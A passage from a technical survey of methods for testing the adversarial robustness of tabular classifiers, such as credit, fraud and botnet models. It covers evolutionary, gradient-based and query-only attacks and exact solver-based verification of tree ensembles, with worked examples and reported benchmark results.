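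The number of generations can also change the conclusion. On the loan network, the success rate was 95.45% after 50 generations and 98.45% after 200. On the network that detects traffic from hijacked computers, it was 12.92% after 100 generations and 99.48% after 500, so a tester who stopped at 100 would have badly overestimated the model's robustness. Each child requires one query, so 100 generations of 100 children take 10,000 queries for each starting row. CAA, a later attack, combines MoEvA2 with a gradient-based search.

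### PermuteAttack: values from real customers

Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, proposed another evolutionary search specifically for validating credit scorecards. To change a feature, it copies that feature's value from a randomly chosen training row. Every value is therefore one that really occurs, and a category never becomes a fraction. The search rewards rows for

(change in the target class's score) − ρ₀ · (number of features changed) − ρ₁ · (distance),

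where ρ₀ and ρ₁ set the price of large changes. Features that had a strong effect on the score are more likely to change again in the next generation.

The test used a random forest with ten trees, trained on 600 rows of the German Credit data, which have 20 features, 13 of them categorical. PermuteAttack flipped the prediction for all 400 test customers. That success rate reveals little about the model, because the search lowers both penalties by 4% whenever it stalls, which allows ever larger changes. The number of features changed is more informative. It averaged only 2.35, or 3.7 when the three most important features were off limits.

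Many of those flips could be correct. One customer's probability of default fell from 0.63 to 0.47 when the search added a guarantor, which is a sensible reason to lend. Another's rose from 0.13 to 0.59 when the search changed the loan's purpose from domestic appliances to a new car and changed the customer's property from savings or life insurance to unknown. That is a large jump for those two changes and deserves a closer look.

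Hashemi and Fathi also ran the search on only three features: age, foreign-worker status and a code that combines sex with marital status. This search flipped 105 of the 400 predictions. A lender that wants these features to have no effect can treat all 105 as violations without knowing whether any of the customers would have repaid.

Copying each value separately can still produce unlikely combinations. A second version of PermuteAttack sorts numeric features into bins with equal numbers of customers and copies values only from customers who match on the other features. To compare the versions, Hashemi and Fathi trained classifiers to tell real rows from generated ones. The classifiers mistook 12% of the first version's rows for real ones and 49% of the second's. The second version's rows seem more realistic, but that version would tend to avoid rare combinations, such as a late customer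 who pays more than the limit, so a tester should probably run both.

### Searching by the cost of each change

If every change has a cost, the search can try combinations in order of total cost, starting with the lowest. With Melo and colleagues' costs for card fraud, using the highest of their costs for changing the amount, the search would try disguising the location (4), changing the amount (26), both (30), switching cards (49), switching cards and disguising the location (53), and so on. The first row that flips the prediction is the lowest-cost row that does, because every row with a lower cost has already failed.

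Simonetto and colleagues describe a version of this idea by Kulynych and colleagues (2018), which treats rows as points on a graph and feasible changes as weighted links between them. The search looks for the path with the lowest total weight to a row that the model classifies differently. Simonetto and colleagues object that the method works only with linear models and takes a lot of computation. The basic search, which extends the lowest-weight path first, needs only the predicted class, so it also works on tree ensembles, but 20 possible changes give 1,048,576 combinations.

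A tester can choose costs that don't represent an attacker's effort, such as one point per changed feature to find the simplest examples first, or more points for unlikely changes to find the most believable ones.

### A 2025 attack with success rates above 95%

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, September 2025) presents an attack on tabular classifiers and describes it as needing only the predicted class. The attack ranks features by their Shapley values and changes the influential ones until the class flips. It then halves the gap to the original row, as HopSkipJump does, and moves features back towards their original values one at a time. Across eight models and five datasets, including credit card approvals, it succeeded on 95.37% to 100% of rows.

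Those rows may not have been feasible. Kazoom and colleagues say that the attack returns every edit to a valid value and enforces "business rules", but they do not list the rules for any dataset or report what share of rows satisfied them. One dataset contains finished games of noughts and crosses, where the number of Xs equals the number of Os or exceeds it by one. Changing one X to an O makes the board impossible, even though both symbols are valid values for a square. The attack's success rate on this dataset was 100% for every model.

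Some successful attacks may also be correct predictions. Another dataset describes a balance scale, which tips towards the side with the larger product of weight and distance. With a weight of 2 at distance 2 on the left and a weight of 1 at distance 3 on the right, the products are 4 and 3, so the scale tips left. Doubling the right-hand weight makes it tip right. A model that changes its answer to match is correct, but the change still counts as a successful attack. The formula gives the true class of every altered row, so checking would have been easy.

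The number of queries is also unclear. Kazoom and colleagues report at most ten iterations per row, but an iteration can take several queries, and estimating the Shapley values takes many more. When Rajhans and Khawarev estimated Shapley values for a neural network, they used 200 feature combinations and 100 background rows, which can mean 20,000 model evaluations to explain one row. An outsider who sees only the class might not be able to make that many queries.

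### Access, queries and feature types

For a tree ensemble that returns scores, it makes sense to run sweeps and small grids first, then PermuteAttack if the table has many categories or MoEvA2 if it has many rules. Methods that use only the predicted class are mainly useful when the score is hidden. The query counts below are for one starting row, except those for random rows, which need no starting row.

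| Method | Output needed | Queries | Feature types |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature sweep | Class or score | 230 for ten values of 23 features | All |
| Grid | Class or score | 10,000 for ten values of four features | All |
| Random rows | Class or score | About 3/p for a fault that covers a share p | All |
| Boundary Attack | Class | About 1.2 million on a large image model | Numeric |
| HopSkipJump | Class | 1,000 to 25,000 in image tests | Numeric |
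| ZOO | Score, which must be smooth | 46 for each set of slopes with 23 features | Numeric |
| Square Attack | Score | 150 in the security test, up to 10,000 on images | Numeric |
| MoEvA2 | Score | Generations × children, such as 100 × 100 | Numeric, and categories if the distance limit allows |
| PermuteAttack | Score | Generations × population | All |
| Cheapest-first search | Class | Up to 2ᵐ for m possible changes | All |
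| The 2025 attack | Class, plus Shapley values | Not reported | All, but with no evidence that the rows are feasible |

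## Searching with gradients

A neural network's loss changes smoothly with its inputs, so a tester who has the network can calculate how the loss responds to each feature instead of estimating it from queries. For a table with 756 features, ZOO needs 1,512 queries to estimate all the slopes once, while a single backward pass calculates them all. Methods that use these slopes were first developed for images, and most later work has tried to make them produce rows that could exist.

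### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the loss and y is the correct class.

Suppose a logistic regression gives the log-odds of default as z = 4a − 2b − 1, where a is the number of months late divided by 4 and b is the last payment divided by 10,000. A customer who is two months late and last paid 4,000 has a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. Her log-odds are 0.2 and her probability of default, p, is 0.55. She defaulted, so the loss is −ln(p), and its slope is 4(p − 1) = −1.8 for a and −2(p − 1) = +0.9 for b. With ε = 0.05, the step lowers a to 0.45 and raises b to 0.45. The log-odds fall to −0.1 and the probability to 0.48, so the model now predicts repayment.

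Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y))).

Here Π pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its starting value. With α = 0.02, the customer's probability falls to 0.52 after one step and 0.49 after two, so the prediction flips when each feature has moved by only 0.04. In a logistic regression the gradient's signs never change, so PGD can't get further than the single step. In a neural network the best direction can change along the way, and PGD can adjust at each step.

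In *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018) applied both methods to credit. They trained a network to predict the grade, from A to G, that Lending Club had given each loan application, and it was right for 94.46% of test rows. Changing each feature by an average of 1.3% made it misclassify 95% of rows. That 95% includes applicants near the line between two grades, whose predicted grade should change after a small change in their features.

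### Fractions, categories and linked columns

In the two-feature example, the single step produces a customer who is 1.8 months late. Rounding this to two months undoes the flip, as it does for HopSkipJump's 1.49 months. Rounding it to one month changes lateness by five times the allowed amount.

Small steps can't change a category. If the columns for three types of housing hold (0, 1, 0), a step of 0.05 might give (0.05, 0.95, 0). Rounding the largest value to 1 and the others to 0 restores the original category. The search would have to move columns by about half their range before the rounded result changed.

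Linked columns are harder because each part of the gradient measures the effect of changing one column while the others stay fixed. Suppose the loss rises by 0.2 for every extra $1,000 of loan and falls by 0.1 for every extra $10 of monthly instalment. The search will raise the loan and cut the instalment, which is impossible at a fixed interest rate and term. For the 36-month loan at 1% a month, an extra $1,000 adds $33.21 to the instalment, so the real effect on the loss is 0.2 − 0.33 = −0.13, and the search should have made the loan smaller. A tester can get the correct slope by putting the instalment formula in front of the network and taking the gradient with respect to the loan alone.

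Sarkar and colleagues avoided the problem with categories by altering only the 44 continuous features. They still altered each feature separately, even though a change in income would change both the debt-to-income and loan-to-income ratios.

### LowProFool: weighting changes by importance

LowProFool, which Ballet and colleagues published in 2019, was an early gradient-based search designed for tables. It looks for the change r that minimises

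L(x + r, t) + λ · ‖v ⊙ r‖,

where t is the class the search wants, v holds the importance of each feature, and λ sets the price of visible changes. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists feature by feature. If income has an importance of 0.6 and the number of pets 0.1, moving income by 0.1 costs as much as moving pets by 0.6.

The weighting directs the search towards features to which a human reviewer would give little attention. This helps a tester find decisions that depend on irrelevant details, but it is less suitable for finding faults like the one in Hall's model, which involves the most important feature.

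LowProFool handles only continuous features and ignores relations between them. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, ran it for 20,000 steps per row on 20 networks. Across all 20, LowProFool found feasible adversarial examples for three starting rows, while their own gradient-based search found them for more than 6,500. They counted infeasible rows as failures, so LowProFool may have flipped many more predictions with such rows.

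### CaFA: rules mined from the data

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) adapted PGD to different column types. Its version, TabPGD, scales each step to the feature's range and rounds whole-number features. For a categorical feature, it adds up each category's gradients over all steps so far and switches to the category with the largest total. An optional extension repeats the search, each time freezing the feature that contributes least, until the search stops succeeding. This reduced the number of changed features by up to half.

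By default, TabPGD lets each numeric feature move by one thirtieth of its range. On Hall's card data, that would allow a September payment to change by about NT$29,100, enough for customer 18421 to pay off her August bill. But the limit for repayment status would be only a third of a month, and because the status is recorded in whole months, it would never change. A tester who wants to vary features with short whole-number scales has to raise the limit.

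CaFA also mines the training data for rules that relate features to each other. Each rule lists conditions that can't all hold between the altered row and a given real row. CaFA tolerates exceptions in up to 1% of cases, so one malformed record doesn't eliminate a useful rule. After TabPGD finds a row that fools the network, a solver changes as few features as it can to make the row satisfy every rule.

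Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the rules on a bank's marketing data. They measured how many real rows each set of rules accepted, and how many rows it rejected after they deliberately broke a known relation in the data.

| Mined rules | Real rows accepted | Broken rows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

With 5,000 mined rules, the search treated about one in nine real customers as impossible. It would be safer to have someone who knows the data confirm the rules before the search uses them.

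In a test on phishing pages, respecting the column types helped more than the solver. The test used an older, more lenient kind of mined rule. Before the solver ran, 77.7% of CaFA's rows fooled the network and satisfied the rules, compared with 3.3% for ordinary PGD. The solver raised CaFA's figure to 87.6%.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to turn altered rows back into working web pages. They edited the code and addresses of 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the altered rows. This worked for up to about 55% of the pages. Adding the mined rules worked no better than changing fewer features, because the rules missed subtle relations such as those between different proportions of links.

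### CAPGD: penalties, repairs and adaptive steps

CAPGD, the search that Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses rules written by people. It tries to maximise

(model's loss) − (sum of the penalties for broken rules).

Their 2021 version of PGD used the same objective but shrank its steps on a fixed schedule. With the ten steps used in the 2024 comparison, the first step is ε/10 and each later step is a tenth as long as the one before. If the steps have exactly those lengths, together they cover only 11% of the allowed distance. This may largely explain why the older search left the accuracy of all five Lending Club networks unchanged.

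CAPGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value hasn't improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size wasn't halved there. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which helps the search keep its direction. After every move, the repair operator recalculates features that an equation determines, such as the instalment. The search runs once from the real row and once from a random row nearby, in case one start leads only to infeasible rows.

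Simonetto and colleagues also switched off each part of their attack in turn. Removing the repair raised the robust accuracy of a TabNet model trained on Lending Club data from 6.3% to 30.4%, but made almost no difference on the other datasets. Removing the adaptive step raised the robust accuracy of a TabNet model that predicted survival in intensive care from 10.2% to 42.3%.

### CAA and the 2024 baseline

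CAA runs CAPGD on every starting row, then runs the slower MoEvA2 only on the rows where CAPGD failed. On one Lending Club network, this took 10 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for MoEvA2 alone.

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five types of network, using an allowed distance of 0.5. With features scaled from 0 to 1, the attack can move one feature by half its range, or all 28 changeable Lending Club features by about 9% of their ranges. As in the earlier MoEvA2 test, it cannot switch a one-hot category because the limit is too small.

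They measured accuracy on one class only, such as unpaid loans or hostile traffic. The table shows the percentage of those rows that each network still classified correctly.

| Network | Loans, unaltered | Loans, CAPGD | Loans, MoEvA2 | Loans, CAA | Botnet, unaltered | Botnet, CAPGD | Botnet, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
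| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

Robust accuracy measured on a single class doesn't count false alarms, so a network that predicted non-payment for every loan would keep 100% robust accuracy and be useless. STG, which learns to ignore some of its inputs, had far higher robust accuracy than the other networks on loans, but a lender would also need to know how many good borrowers it misclassified.

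TabularBench, a public benchmark by the same group, provides datasets, rules and trained networks for testing with CAA. All of its deep networks proved vulnerable. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) reran CAA on these networks and got similar results for Lending Club, from 0.0% for RLN to 52.6% for STG. They also tested tree ensembles, on which only the MoEvA2 half of CAA works. XGBoost fell from 67.9% to 10.3% and a random forest from 64.6% to 27.5%.

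### Tabular foundation models

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are networks pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. They take labelled training rows as context and use them to classify new rows, so they need no training on a lender's own data. Djilani and colleagues gave the models up to 10,000 context rows, attacked both with the same distance limit of 0.5, and again measured only one class.

Under CAA on Lending Club, TabPFNv2 kept 8.5% robust accuracy and TabICL 10.2%. Both foundation models did better than four of the five specialised networks, which kept between 0.0% and 5.6%, and about as well as XGBoost. The fifth, STG, kept 52.6%. Elsewhere, the paper gives figures of 9.0% to 9.9% for TabPFNv2, a difference that doesn't affect the comparison.

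Many of the successful attacks on loans may not have exposed a mistake. Even without an attack, only 34% of the loans that TabPFNv2 predicted would go unpaid did go unpaid. The rest were repaid, so "repaid" may also be the better prediction for many of the altered loans. The low robust accuracy shows that the predictions are easy to change, but it doesn't show how often the new predictions are wrong.

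The attack also depends on how much of the context the attacker knows. When two copies of TabPFNv2 had the same context, adversarial rows found on one cut the other's accuracy on Lending Club to 9.2%. When the first copy had only a tenth of the context, the second copy's accuracy fell only to 46.0%. The difference was much smaller on the intensive-care data, where accuracy fell to 30.8% with the full context and 36.9% with a tenth of it.

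### Using one model to search another

Adversarial examples found on one model often fool others. A tester can therefore run a gradient-based search on a surrogate model and try the resulting rows on a tree ensemble, which has no useful gradient. Foundation models make convenient surrogates because they need only labelled rows. The tester could label those rows with the tree ensemble's predictions, so that the surrogate imitates the ensemble.

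Djilani and colleagues took the rows that CAA had found on each model and ran them through the others. The table shows the resulting accuracy of XGBoost and the random forest (RF), in percent.

| Rows found on | Loans, XGBoost | Loans, RF | Phishing, XGBoost | Phishing, RF | Intensive care, XGBoost | Intensive care, RF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 67.9 | 64.6 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 80.4 | 49.3 |
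| TabPFNv2 | 32.7 | 30.8 | 53.1 | 82.2 | 57.3 | 29.0 |
| TabICL | 36.8 | 34.8 | 61.3 | 86.5 | 56.7 | 27.7 |
| VIME | 10.2 | 6.5 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 66.5 | 42.6 |
| The same model | 10.3 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 48.3 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

The foundation models were useful surrogates but rarely the best ones. On the loan data, both did much worse than VIME. On the intensive-care data, they were the best surrogates for XGBoost. TabNet was the best for the random forest, cutting its accuracy to 11.9%. No surrogate worked well everywhere, so trying several makes sense.

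On the loan data, rows found by searching VIME reduced the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, while searching the forest directly reduced it only to 27.5%. The direct search therefore missed many adversarial examples within the limit. Trying rows found on another model takes one query per row and can show a tester that a direct search was too weak.

### Changing the context

Because foundation models learn a task from their context, changing the context can make them harder to fool. Djilani and colleagues replaced context rows with adversarially altered versions that kept their correct labels, without changing the networks' weights. Their method splits the context into five parts and attacks each part while the model uses the others as context, for up to 20 rounds. The altered rows stay within a distance of 0.3 of the originals.

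On Lending Club, this raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy under CAA from 9.9% (the paper's highest figure for that baseline) to 41.2%, and TabICL's from 10.2% to 39.6%. Accuracy on unaltered loans hardly changed. Retraining TabPFNv2's weights on similar rows gave only 12.0%. Adversarial training of TabTransformer, a specialised network, gave 69.9%.

The measured improvement depended heavily on the choice of search. On phishing pages, Djilani and colleagues also built a context using only CAPGD, a gradient-based search. This raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAPGD from 47.6% to 94.7%, but its accuracy under CAA only from 25.2% to 25.9%. The new context had stopped CAPGD from finding adversarial examples, but nearly all of them still existed.

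### Kernel machines and misleading gradients

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared neural networks with an older kind of model. A kernel machine scores a row by its similarity to each training row:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where K measures similarity and αᵢ is the weight of training row i. The study used CaFA on three tables: census incomes, bank marketing and phishing pages. The distance limits were 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075 of each feature's range.

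Yadav and colleagues conclude from their image and table experiments that kernel machines are more robust than networks without adversarial training. The evidence is weaker for tables, where they used only CaFA. They acknowledge that searches tuned for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They also didn't compare kernel machines with boosted trees, the main alternative for tabular data.

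Their image experiments show how much a gradient search can overestimate robustness. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, a model that approximates a kernel machine with random features kept 84.62% accuracy under PGD, a gradient search, but 30.12% under a query-only search with the same limit. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

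### Why a failed gradient search does not show robustness

Rounding can make the gradient vanish. Suppose a network with a single output assigns log-odds of 20 to a borrower who defaulted. In the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use, the predicted probability of default, p, rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is proportional to p − 1, so it is zero for every feature, and neither the fast gradient sign method nor PGD can move from the starting row. Taking the gradient of the log-odds instead of the loss avoids this problem.

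In other cases the gradient is informative but the search can't satisfy the rules. The botnet data have 360 rules, and CAPGD failed on every row for all five networks. MoEvA2 then found a feasible adversarial example for every hostile row that TabNet had classified correctly. A tester who stopped after CAPGD would have reported 96.1% robust accuracy for TabNet when the real figure was zero. TabICL showed a similar gap on phishing pages, where its robust accuracy was 82.9% under CAPGD and 20.2% under CAA.

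A model that also survives MoEvA2 may still not be robust. The RLN botnet network kept 94.0% accuracy after 100 generations of MoEvA2, but fell to zero after 1,000. More CAPGD steps made no difference on the botnet data. TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longer MoEvA2 search, which is better evidence of robustness but not proof.

Testers can check for a weak search by widening the distance limit. Every row within a distance of 1 is also within 5, so widening the limit can't raise a model's true robust accuracy. Yet under CAA, the measured robust accuracy of STG on Lending Club rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. For at least a tenth of the loans, the wider search must have missed adversarial examples that the narrower search had found.

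## Exact search in tree ensembles

A query-only or gradient-based search may find nothing even when adversarial examples exist. For a tree ensemble, a solver can either find an example or prove that none exists.

Exact search works on a tree ensemble because its tests compare features with a finite set of numbers, called split points. These divide the possible rows into finitely many cells, and all rows in a cell get the same score, so checking one row per cell would cover every possible row. A neural network's score usually varies continuously, so it has no such list of cells to check.

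The two-tree credit model has four cells, few enough to check by hand. Larger ensembles have far too many to list, so a solver has to rule out large groups of cells at once.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Kantchelian and colleagues turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a list of linear equations and inequalities, some of whose variables must be whole numbers, with a quantity to minimise. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi accept these programs. The encoding works as follows:

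1. Each split point gets a variable p, which is 1 if the feature is below that point and 0 if not. Trees that split at the same point share the variable.
2. Split points on the same feature must agree. A payment below 5,000 is also below 40,000, so in rising order the variables must satisfy p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.
3. Each leaf gets a variable l between 0 and 1, and the leaf variables in a tree add up to 1.
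4. The leaves must match the tests above them. At the root, the leaf variables on the "below" side add up to p and the others to 1 − p. At later tests they add up to at most these amounts, because the row may never reach the test.
5. The log-odds are the sum of v · l over all leaves, where v is the leaf's value. This sum must be on the wrong side of the threshold.

Only the p variables need to be explicitly constrained to integers. Once they have values, the other constraints force one leaf variable in each tree to be 1 and the others to be 0.

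The search minimises the distance from the starting row. Within a cell, each feature of the nearest row is either unchanged or at the cell's nearest edge, so each feature has only a few possible distances, one for each interval between split points. A weighted sum of the p variables can represent all of these distances. The encoding can minimise the number of changed features, the total change, the sum of squared changes or the largest single change.

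Linear feasibility rules can be added directly to the program as constraints. For example, if a category is encoded in K one-hot columns, let pᵢ be 1 when column i holds 0, and 0 otherwise. The rule that exactly one column holds 1 is then p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1.

### An answer and a proof from the two-tree model

Suppose a customer with a credit limit of 40,000 is two months late and has paid 20,000. The tester wants the nearest row in which the payment is at least 40,000 and the model still predicts default. Three variables are enough:

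- a is 1 if the customer is less than 1.5 months late.
- b is 1 if the payment is under 5,000.
- c is 1 if the payment is under 40,000.

Neither tree splits at 40,000, so c is there only to express the question. Each tree has a single test, so a and b determine the leaves, and the log-odds are 0.9 − 2.5a + 0.9b. If the distance is the change in months plus the change in payment in units of 10,000, the program is:

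minimise a + 1.5b − 2c + 2

subject to b ≤ c, c = 0 and 0.9 − 2.5a + 0.9b > 0.

The distance is 1 for cutting the delay to one month, 1.5 for cutting the payment to just under 5,000, and 2 for raising it to 40,000.

Setting c to 0 forces b to be 0, and then the log-odds are positive only if a is 0. The solver therefore returns a customer who is still two months late and has paid exactly 40,000. The distance is 2, the log-odds are 0.9 and the probability of default is 0.71.

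If tree B's leaf for payments of 5,000 or more is −1.6 instead of −0.6, the log-odds become −0.1 − 2.5a + 1.9b, which can't exceed −0.1 when b is 0. The program has no solution, so the model never predicts default for a customer who pays 40,000 or more, however late they are.

Solvers find such proofs by branch and bound. They first let the whole-number variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. If even this version has no solution, as here, the proof is complete. Otherwise they split the problem into cases, such as a = 0 and a = 1, and drop every case that has no solution or can't improve on the best row so far.

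### Putting the over-limit question to a solver

Hall's grid tried 10,000 rows around one customer. The encoding had been public since 2015, so he could instead have asked a solver whether any customer satisfies these conditions:

- The September repayment status is a whole number of at least 2.
- The September payment P is at least the credit limit L.
- The new charges, which are the September bill minus the August bill plus P, are between 0 and L.
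- The log-odds of default are above 0.

The p variables only place the payment and the limit in intervals, while P ≥ L compares the amounts themselves. The tester therefore adds a variable for each amount and ties it to its split points. With split points at 5,000 and 40,000 and a maximum payment of 1,000,000, the tie is

5,000(1 − b) + 35,000(1 − c) ≤ P ≤ 5,000 + 35,000(1 − b) + 960,000(1 − c).

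When b and c are both 0, this gives 40,000 ≤ P ≤ 1,000,000.

If the solver found a row, scoring it would give the exact score of a late customer who paid over the limit, which Hall's notebook lacks. If it found none, Hall would know that the fault can't occur under these rules. He could also have dropped the last condition and minimised the log-odds. A minimum above 0 would mean that no late customer could avoid a default prediction by paying the limit or more, whatever else was in their record.

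For a single customer whose other values stay fixed, the monotonicity constraint makes a solver unnecessary. The score can't rise as the payment increases, so the largest allowed payment gives the lowest score, and one query at that payment shows whether any payment would reverse the prediction. This fails when the September bill falls as the payment rises, because under Hall's constraints a smaller bill can raise the score.

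Hall's model has 101 trees, which a solver can easily handle. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports glitches in much larger models.

### Moving between neighbouring leaf combinations

Kantchelian and colleagues also built a faster search that gives no proof. At each step it changes the one feature that moves the score furthest in the desired direction, and it stops when the class flips.

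Trying every useful change to a single feature is slow. An ensemble of 1,000 trees, each four tests deep, has 15,000 tests, so there can be up to 15,000 changes to try. Scoring each changed row takes 4,000 tests, for a total of 60 million. A faster method sends the row down both branches of a test if changing one feature would allow it, and abandons a branch as soon as it would require changing a second feature. This method visits each of the ensemble's 15,000 tests and 16,000 leaves at most once.

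Each step moves the row from one combination of leaves to another. A local search can also work in the opposite direction, starting from a row whose prediction has already flipped. It crosses one split point at a time and keeps each move that brings the row closer to the original without changing the prediction back. Both versions can get stuck when every neighbouring combination is worse but a better one is two moves away.

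A quick local search can help an exact search by giving it a starting point. On a model that was very hard to search, Kantchelian and colleagues gave the solver the adversarial row their local search had found, then let it look for an hour for rows closer to the original.

### Bounds from compatible leaves

A tester who only wants to rule out high scores may not need a full search. The tester can remove the leaves that the rows in question can't reach, then add up the highest remaining leaf value from each tree. None of those rows can score above this sum, so if the sum is below the threshold, their scores are too. In the altered two-tree model, rows with a payment of 40,000 can reach only the −1.6 leaf in tree B, so their scores are at most 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, which proves the same result without a solver.

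This bound is often too loose, because the highest-scoring leaves of different trees may require contradictory feature values. Suppose a third tree, C, also splits at 1.5 months and gives +0.8 to punctual customers and −0.2 to late ones. The bound becomes 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.8 = 0.7, but no customer who is late enough to get the 1.5 can also get the 0.8 for being punctual.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes a remedy called MERGE, which Hongge Chen and colleagues published in 2019. Two leaves are compatible if at least one row can reach both. MERGE merges groups of trees and keeps only combinations of compatible leaves. Merging A and C gives −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2 for punctual customers and 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 for late ones. The new bound is 1.3 − 1.6 = −0.3, so the model never predicts default for a customer who pays 40,000.

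MERGE was designed to find how far a row can move before its class might flip. It usually tests ten distances, shrinking the distance if the bound allows a flip and extending it if not. If the trees merge in pairs, 100 trees need only seven rounds, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially, and the method often stalls after a few rounds. It produces an actual row only if it finishes.

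### Veritas

Veritas, which Devos and colleagues introduced, builds leaf combinations one tree at a time. For each partial combination, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. It always extends the combination with the highest total.

In the three-tree example, with a payment of at least 40,000, the total is 0.7 before the search chooses a leaf. Choosing the late leaf in tree A lowers the total to 1.5 − 1.6 − 0.2 = −0.3, and choosing the punctual leaf lowers it to −1.0 − 1.6 + 0.8 = −1.8. Both totals are below 0, so the search can stop after one tree.

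At every point in the search, the highest total is an upper limit on the score, so a tester who stops early still has a valid bound. To find complete rows sooner, Veritas multiplies the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor between 0 and 1, which favours combinations that are nearly complete. If the factor is 0.5 and the search returns a row with an output of 1.2, the highest possible output is at most 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4. Veritas then raises the factor and continues from there.

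A tester has an answer as soon as the upper limit on the score falls below the threshold or a complete row scores above it. Veritas also accepts rules on the features and discards partial combinations that break them.

Devos and colleagues report that Veritas was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods and gave tighter bounds when it couldn't finish. Later tests show that its advantage depends on the question being asked.

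### Sensitive pairs

So far the solver has looked for one row. To find out whether a feature has too much influence, it can look for two rows that differ only in that feature. Ahmad and colleagues call a model sensitive to a set of features F if there are rows x and x′ that agree on everything outside F and satisfy

f(x) ≥ 0.5 + g and f(x′) ≤ 0.5 − g,

where f is the predicted probability and g is a margin. The margin excludes flips between two uncertain predictions. In their own two-tree example, changing one feature moves the log-odds from −1.1 to 0.7, while changing another moves them from 10.1 to −9.9.

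With a margin of 0.15, the two-tree credit model is sensitive to lateness, because the score of a customer who has paid 5,000 rises from 0.17 to 0.71 when they become two months late. The model isn't sensitive to payment, even with a margin of zero, because changing the payment never moves a customer's score across 0.5. Insensitivity is desirable for a protected feature such as sex, but payment ought to affect the decision, so the model's insensitivity to it exposes the fault. A tester can therefore also run the check on features that ought to matter and treat a proof of insensitivity as a warning.

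The definition misses changes on one side of 0.5. A feature that raised the probability of default from 0.05 to 0.45 would pass.

The checker SensPB (Ahmad et al., 2025) encodes two copies of the row and makes them share every split-point variable outside F. Its solver adds up whole-number weights, so SensPB multiplies each leaf value by a precision factor and rounds it, always in the direction that favours finding a pair. If SensPB finds no pair, the model has none, but a pair it finds may fall slightly short of the margin. With 100 trees and the settings in the tests, a score could miss the required log-odds of 0.62 by about 0.10, so the tester should score both rows again with the unrounded leaf values.

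The tests checked one feature at a time with a limit of one hour. The table shows the average seconds per feature for SensPB, Veritas and a general logic solver.

| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB | Veritas | Logic solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 5 | 5.8 | 198.1 | 57.2 |
| RNA sequences | 80 | 4 | 8.3 | 346.2 | 106 |
| Two handwritten digits | 50 | 6 | 14.9 | Timed out | Timed out |
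| IJCNN benchmark | 60 | 8 | 330.7 | Out of memory | Timed out |
| Particle physics | 100 | 8 | 1,188 | Timed out | Timed out |

On the last two models, SensPB also timed out for some features. The comparison puts Veritas at a disadvantage because it had to find the largest possible difference between two rows, while SensPB could stop at the first pair that met the margin. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that Veritas had already outperformed the 2016 encoding at searching around a single row.

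### A faster encoding for pairs

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) returns to the 2016 encoding. This encoding is slower than SensPB when applied directly to two copies of a row. The paper's tool, SViM, speeds it up by supplying facts that the solver would otherwise have to derive.

If no test on the way to a leaf uses a feature in F, either both rows reach that leaf or neither does. Such leaves add the same amount to both scores and cancel out. The remaining leaves therefore account for the whole difference in log-odds, which is at least 2δ, where δ is the log-odds of a probability of 0.5 + g. SViM adds this bound as a much shorter inequality and sets the solver to maximise the difference. Neither step changes which pairs are valid.

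Varshney and colleagues ran 1,290 single-feature searches with a limit of one hour each. On the 1,103 that took at least a second, SViM was on average about eight times as fast as the 2016 encoding and five times as fast as SensPB. SViM never timed out, while the 2016 encoding timed out 153 times and SensPB 205 times.

The largest models, trained on German credit data, had 800 trees with a maximum depth of 5 or 6. The deepest reached a depth of 8 but had only 60 trees, so the results don't cover ensembles that are both that large and that deep. Searches became faster when up to five features could vary together, because the solver had fewer shared values to choose for the two rows.

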